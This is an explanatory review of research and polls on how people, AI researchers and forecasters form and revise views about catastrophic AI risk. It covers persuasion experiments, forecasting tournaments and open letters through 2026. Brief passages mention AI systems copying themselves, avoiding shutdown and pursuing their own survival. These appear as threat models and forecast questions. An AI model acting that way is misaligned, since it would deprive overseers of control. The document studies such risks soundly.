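Most dangers have no incident to point to yet, but people can imagine one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives under a possible future. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The program uses the answers to write an opening and plan a plot, then suggests phrases as the participant continues the story, which takes six or seven minutes.

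Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the program in two randomised experiments, neither of them about AI risk. One had 1,007 participants and used a story about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The other had 894 participants and used a story about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In each experiment, one comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and a second used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

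| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the issue is close, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Feeling that the issue is close, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

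If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average writer felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the readers did. Writing made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it had a large effect on policy views only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people's opinions on science funding were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, and people's views on it depended more on their ideology. The program also tended to have larger effects on people who knew little about the issue.

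If this explanation is correct, a similar exercise about AI might have worked better in 2022 than it would now, after years of heavy coverage. Of the 78 substantive criticisms of the satellite exercise, 29 were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about human extinction would probably attract more such complaints. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The technique could also make an invented danger feel close as easily as a real one. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effects may have been brief.

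### Does using AI make people more worried?

Most Americans have now used AI, so they don't have to imagine the technology itself. The evidence on how using it affects people's views seems contradictory. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, frequent users were more concerned than non-users about extinction from AI. The two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

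Age explains some of this difference. Of adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and younger people are more likely to use AI. But age probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if every frequent user had been under 30, we would expect about 60% of them to be concerned based on age alone, and the actual figure was 63%. Many frequent users were surely older, so the expected figure would be lower. Perhaps people who already thought AI was powerful were more eager to try it and more afraid of it.

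An experiment can rule out such explanations, and the best one suggests the opposite effect. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) studied 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though most rarely or never used them. In July 2023, participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two texts and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers randomly encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

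Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Their fear of losing their jobs didn't change on average. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative, so participants who tried to give the expected answers would have moved in the opposite direction.

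The two findings are compatible. The poll compared people who had chosen whether to use AI, while the experiment measured the effect of one short session with it. A person who gets help with an email learns that AI is useful, but learns little about whether a much more powerful system would stay under control. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after trying chatbots partly because they had expected such abilities to take decades, an expectation most people never had. An agent that works unsupervised for hours might leave a different impression than ChatGPT did in 2023.

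More recent surveys again find that users think better of AI overall than non-users do. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had negative opinions of generative AI's abilities and impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive. Only 6.5% of participants were non-users, however. Worry may also keep people from using AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) takes this view and treats concern about AI's effects on society as a predictor of how often people use it. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell from surveys whether the opinions or the use came first.

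Users have a better opinion of AI than non-users, but not on every issue. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 31% of heavy users expected AI to harm education, compared with 49% of non-users. But 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected it to harm employment, and 69% and 68% expected it to harm privacy. Apparently, people can find AI helpful every day and still expect others to lose their jobs because of it.

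The spread of AI has not calmed Americans as a whole, either. According to Rutgers, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, but anger about AI rose over the same period. The Quinnipiac University Poll also reported growing use and more negative views in March 2026. Almost half of daily users (48%) told Rutgers they were worried about AI, nearly the same share as all adults. Daily users were much more confident that they understood how AI works, but they judged only 49% of factual statements about it correctly, compared with 48% for everyone.

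### Does one worry lead to another?

The main objection to concrete messages is that worry about jobs or children may never turn into worry about catastrophe. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who were more concerned about any one of 16 dangers tended to be more concerned about all the others, which at first sight suggests that one worry might turn into another. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, and Travis M. found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers.

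But this doesn't show that one worry causes another. Someone who distrusts technology may worry about scams, job losses and superintelligence alike. Making that person more afraid of scams wouldn't necessarily affect their view of superintelligence.

The ranking of the 16 dangers also complicates the claim that concrete dangers worry people more. Jobs came fourth and superintelligence 13th, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. However, low-quality AI content, which many people see every day, came 14th, and relationships with AI came 15th. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three, although few Americans have lived under an authoritarian government. People seem to care about how serious a danger is as well as how familiar it is. The order of dangers ranked close together could be due to chance, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve.

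Travis M. also describes an experiment within the survey, in which about half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each danger and the others also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers cloning a child's voice to get money from a parent. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Many participants may already have known such examples, since 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

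Opposition to new local data centres jumped in the four months between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026, but the share of people expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Four months may be too short for worries to spread, and the surveys had no question about extinction. Still, a campaign that turns people against data centres won't necessarily turn them against AI in general.

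In one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines made readers a little more concerned about present harms, which is slight evidence of spillover in the opposite direction. Engagious told all its participants about present problems before future ones, so we can't tell from its tests whether the present problems made the later warnings more persuasive.

Trippenbach and colleagues mostly hope for a different kind of spillover, from one policy to another. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and these rules might also reduce catastrophic risks, even if the public doesn't believe in those risks. They compare this to the way separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They concede that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

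This route looks less promising for jobs, even though jobs came first in their ranking. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect Americans from job losses caused by AI, 54% wanted it to create good jobs and 17% preferred direct payments. Neither policy would make a powerful AI system easier to control. People worried about jobs could even oppose those worried about extinction if halting AI development caused a recession.

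## Do AI researchers and forecasters change their minds?

AI researchers and professional forecasters have changed their minds about how fast AI is advancing, but much less about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Discussion doesn't seem to bring them together. In 2023, 22 well-informed people spent eight weeks discussing the danger. Their typical estimates of it were 25 percentage points apart at the start and 20 points apart at the end, and only some of that change came from persuasion.

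### What researchers object to

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence and asking for their views. According to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical texts on the subject by other machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. But people can like a text without being persuaded by it, as with the decoy about music in AI Impacts' poll.

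Severin Field compiled a list of common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who responded, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Fewer agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37%) or that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly (35%).

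Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. A person can consistently find talk of doom exaggerated and still want someone to work on the problem.

### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

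Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from research on AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers (a correlation of −0.23). The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

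Field suggests that experts' scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't establish this, because people who are already worried about AI go looking for the research. Teaching sceptics about the research might not change their minds.

The make-up of the sample is another reason for caution. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the study. They know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. Even a group that small could produce much of the −0.23 correlation. Repeating the calculation for academics alone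 would be a better test.

Field included an experiment, which avoids these problems. Respondents rated their agreement with the objections before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. These were a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a vivid scenario of the near future from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a *Wired* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

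Field takes this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that trends on a graph can't predict the future. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. An experiment that small would usually fail to detect an effect the size of the one Hoes and Gilardi found for extinction headlines, so experts may be just as persuadable as the public.

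### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In every published wave, the median researcher has put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 5% or more, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 wave was the largest, with 2,778 respondents out of about 20,000 people contacted. One version of the question produced a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note, because a minority gave much higher figures.

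In 2023, Grace randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, and one version had a median answer of 10% instead of 5%. The median had also been 5% in 2016, so it changed more with the wording than it had over seven years of AI progress, including the release of ChatGPT.

Researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities were much less stable. In the 2023 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, such a large shift might be expected to raise estimates of the danger too. Some researchers may have raised their estimates while others lowered them, but a survey that samples new people each time can't detect this. Someone who means "unlikely but possible" may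 also just write 5%, regardless of the year.

Critics have asked whether people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to assume an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the estimates would be too high. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence for her view is that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken part because of it. Their answers also count against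 Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains scepticism.

AI researchers are more optimistic when asked about AI in general. In summer 2024, University College London surveyed more than 4,200 of them and found that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). Only 4% of those invited responded, compared with 15% for Grace's 2023 survey. The two results are compatible because a researcher can expect great benefits from AI and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

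In October 2025, Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 wave were "coming soon". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a different survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference doesn't show that they changed their minds, because a researcher who has always put the risk at 5% could hold it.

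### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, gave people much longer to change their minds in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the chances of global disasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and the others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that helped others forecast better.

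Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe after months of debate and millions of written words, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert ended with a 20% estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 9%. The groups were further apart on AI in relative terms. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters put them at about 2% and 0.4%.

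The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive version. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, held video calls and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these median answers:

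| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell by five points, but the sceptics don't account for all of the change. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. The sceptics' estimates hardly changed, and the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times theirs.

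The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the project shows how people with firm views respond to debate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. An undecided engineer's views might have changed much more in eight weeks, just as newcomers' views changed more than experts' at the Harvard event.

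### Why eight weeks of discussion changed so little

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Both groups also gave fairly high odds that AI would eventually do severe harm, which included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. But the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the next thousand years. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

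These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics reasoned that rapid extinction is unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and pointed out that large mammals on most continents died out after humans arrived. Both analogies are reasonable, and past evidence can't easily settle which one fits AI.

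A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain why such assumptions matter. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start from identical probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. Rational people can therefore still disagree if their starting probabilities differ. The theorem doesn't explain where those probabilities come from or whose are better.

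An event that both sides accepted as a test could reduce their disagreement where discussion didn't, but the participants found no decisive one due by 2030. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar research group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

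There is a mathematical reason why tests tend to look so weak in advance. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. In an example from the institute, a person who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. The other result must then raise it to 29.7%:

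0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.12% who would go up to 20% after some event can't give that event more than a 0.6% chance, since 0.12 divided by 20 is 0.006. Sceptics must be almost sure that an event that would convert them will never happen, but they could still be converted. They said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them more than theory, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly that kind of demonstration, though hacking a company is not the same as avoiding shutdown.

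The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Suppose that extinction requires six things to be true, each of which depends on the one before. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance arrives at 19% overall, while someone who gives each 33% arrives at 0.13%. These totals are close to the two groups' final medians, though neither person is extremely confident about any single step. If the first person proved one step beyond doubt, the second person's total would rise only to 0.4%. However, if there are several routes to catastrophe, a failed step blocks only one of them, so the total risk is higher than one chain suggests.

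Finally, people on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests there is important new information. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group's views may take a long time to change.

People may be no more stubborn about AI risk than about other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from various fields who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs, and about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, even though many of them could run an experiment together, which is impossible for human extinction.

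### How their predictions turned out

By September 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
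|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen, for example. The institute found no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The four AI questions are too few to show whether the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. They also tested expectations about AI's abilities, whereas much of the dispute is about AI's goals and how society will respond.

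AI has continued to surprise experts. In 2025 the institute began a new study that regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported that OpenAI's models solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. That was 14 years before the deadline, though it doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong.

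### Did they revise their views in 2025 and 2026?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that the same people gave to some of the same questions in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Participants forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

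On this question, informed people changed their minds more than the public did, and the superforecasters closed about half the gap with the experts. Most individuals changed their forecasts only slightly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

Superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's importance the most, but they were also the most hopeful about its effects. In the 2026 round, 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

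*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their predicted dates for the arrival of AGI in 2025, then brought them forward again in 2026. These reversals suggest that forecasters who work closely on AI respond to evidence, at least when new evidence arrives every few months.

It is harder to tell whether forecasters have revised their estimates of catastrophe. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The newest comparable figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in May and June 2026, which also defined catastrophe as a tenth of humanity dying within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.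 AI experts in the 2022 tournament put it at 12%, without either condition. The panel is a different group of experts, but the comparison gives no sign that experts in general have become much more pessimistic.

The 2026 forecasts suggest how surprise at AI's progress could turn into concern. If an expert accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only the slow and rapid scenarios, a 20% chance of rapid progress implies an overall risk of 3.6%. If a year of startling results raises that chance to 50%, the risk rises to 6%. That is a large relative increase, but a survey could easily miss it if respondents answer in round numbers.

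Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. But MIT counted $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, and both are far more likely than the death of hundreds of millions of people.

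Superforecasters had been the more sceptical group about extinction in 2022, but they gave the highest estimate when the institute asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

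## Do open letters and insiders' warnings move opinion?

Open letters and public resignations have exposed a mass audience to the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some politicians have adopted their language. Public opinion has changed much less. In the few cases where a pollster asked the same question before and after a major warning, the answers hardly changed.

### Four collective statements

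AI researchers, company employees and other public figures have put their names to four prominent statements since 2023.

| Date | Statement | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute | Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 33,000 others | A pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
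| May 2023 | The extinction statement, from the Center for AI Safety | Prominent AI researchers, heads of AI companies and other public figures | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority |
| October 2025 | The superintelligence statement, from the Future of Life Institute | AI experts and public figures | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
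| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down |

The pause letter contained the most argument. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, its signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also raised concerns about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The extinction statement was a single sentence without reasons, so people could sign it without agreeing on how AI might kill everyone or what governments should do about it.

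"Pacing the Frontier" asked for less, but its signatories were building the technology themselves. They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

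*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces an early count of signatories by company. They made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and were probably rough, and people who didn't sign may still have agreed with the statement.

Statements with many signatories tend to be vague. Nate Soares complained that the "emerging risks" in "Pacing the Frontier" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines that replace humanity. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer names.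 The 1,200 signatures therefore show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### The warnings of September 2026

Individual insiders were blunter. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the power of its technology.

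Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he considered the risk from existing models low but worried about what might happen if AI began to improve itself.

Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes it as the most detailed plan from any industry leader. Amodei wanted the leading companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, including desks, badges and company laptops. He also wanted democratic governments to help companies coordinate and to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Altman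 agreed that progress should be slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected to a coordinated slowdown.

### How a warning might work

A letter or resignation could influence opinion by attracting news coverage, giving people information, making a view respectable, or signalling that experts agree.

There is strong evidence that warnings attract attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can count several times, but few messages about AI have spread so far. Warnings also influence what pollsters ask. YouGov wrote its first question about a pause because of the 2023 letter, and Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the extinction statement within four days of its publication.

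People often learn from a warning what insiders believe, rather than why they believe it. In September 2026, Axios reported an "online panic" after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, often at 10% or 20%. This was news to anyone who had assumed that the builders of AI thought it was safe. But the estimates that spread furthest were not typical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100. That estimate is lower than Hubinger's and covers a much longer period.

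There is some evidence that warnings make a view respectable among politicians and company leaders. In 2023, the call for a pause in AI development came from the Future of Life Institute, outside the industry. By July 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were asking for the tools to slow it. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Days later, the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger when he called for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio.

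These examples show politicians using the warnings, but not necessarily changing their minds because of them. The American lawmakers had already written AI safety laws. In June, Anthropic had already called for a global mechanism for pausing AI, so "Pacing the Frontier" may have resulted from changing views inside the companies as much as it caused them.

The statement did change some people's expectations about politics. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who led *AI 2027*, became more optimistic that the world would choose a careful path, largely because of that day's news. Mowshowitz also became more hopeful. Both were already alarmed about AI, and it encouraged them to learn that so many employees shared their concern. A warning can evidently give hope to people who thought no insider would speak up, even if it frightens others who thought insiders were calm.

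### Does it matter who signed?

YouGov ran a small randomised test of whether signatories affect opinion. Its first poll about a pause, on 3 April 2023, told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, but it didn't mention any critics. A few days later, YouGov randomly divided 1,000 people among three versions of the question. Rethink Priorities then asked its own, more balanced version. The last column below excludes people who were neutral or unsure.

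| Poll in April 2023 | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 leaders | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No leaders or critics | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Over 1,000 leaders | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Over 1,000 leaders, and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | "Some" leaders, and others who disagreed | 51% | 25% | 67% |

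Mentioning the leaders raised support by four points compared with the plain question. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But each version went to only about 330 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 12 points. The signatures could therefore have had a useful effect, though not a huge one.

The version that mentioned the leaders also quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", which the plain version left out. Some of the four points may therefore have come from the quotation rather than from the leaders' names.

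The same wording got 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, a bigger gap than the one between the randomised versions. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The letter may have been fresher in people's minds on 3 April, or the earlier questions may have influenced the answers. People in the first poll had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while those in the second had just considered AI and eight other ways humanity might end, most of which were unrelated to technology.

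Comparing YouGov's poll with Rethink Priorities' suggests that the balance of experts might matter more than the presence of critics. YouGov's balanced version set more than 1,000 technology leaders against unnamed "critics", so the experts still seemed to be on one side. Elsey and Moss, of Rethink Priorities, put technology leaders on both sides and found support for a pause nine points lower. They also counted 20% of people as neutral and recruited respondents differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of disagreement among experts. Two-thirds of the people who took a side in their poll still favoured a pause.

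People's reports of how famous signatories affect them are hard to interpret. In a six-country survey by the company Sortlist, 25% of respondents said they trusted the pause letter more because Musk had signed it (Wodecki, 2023, *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI*). But people are poor judges of what persuades them, as shown by the success of the decoy argument about music in AI Impacts' poll. A supporter of the pause who likes Musk may credit his signature for a view they would have held anyway.

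Other tests of whether expert opinion persuades people have had mixed results. The argument from expert opinion came last in AI Impacts' poll. In Engagious's focus groups, warnings from named executives did not move conservatives, but liberals found them fairly convincing.

The Existential Risk Observatory found larger changes when people saw experts make their case at length. In April 2023 it asked 300 Americans whether AI companies should pause for at least six months, before and after they saw one of several news items. The share who said yes rose from 24% to 39% on average, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if companies didn't rose from 22% to 35%. The two most effective items featured academics who argued for a pause, the computer scientist Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC. After each of these, 54% said yes, but the share fell after a Fox News item.

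The CNN and CNBC segments featured experts and also gave reasons, so it is unclear which persuaded people. Like the Observatory's other studies, this study had no control group. It also let people answer "maybe", which probably helps explain why just 24% said yes at the start, in the same month that YouGov and Rethink Priorities found majorities for a pause.

### The analogy with climate change

Researchers have studied messages about expert agreement much more thoroughly for climate change than for AI risk. In a 27-country experiment published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation. Its effects on their own beliefs and worry were about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and it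 did not directly increase support for public action.

If warnings about AI work in the same way, a letter might correct people's beliefs about what experts think but do little to change people's own views. Axios's account of the September panic fits the first of these effects, since the news was mainly that researchers took extinction seriously.

The analogy with climate change is limited, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that the climate is already changing, while AI experts disagree about a disaster that may never happen. A truthful message about AI would have to include both the typical researcher's estimate, which is a small but not negligible chance of disaster, and the far higher estimates of a minority. That could reassure people who had assumed the experts were more frightened. On the other hand, views about AI may be easier to change, since many people have held their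 views about climate change for decades.

### Opinion before and after the warnings

The best way to test a letter's effect on public opinion is to ask people the same question shortly before and after it appears. The extinction statement and the warnings of 2026 come closest to allowing this test.

| Warning | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Worries about AI at most a little in daily life (Rethink Priorities) | 71% in April | 68% in June |
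| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 46% in April | 43% in November |
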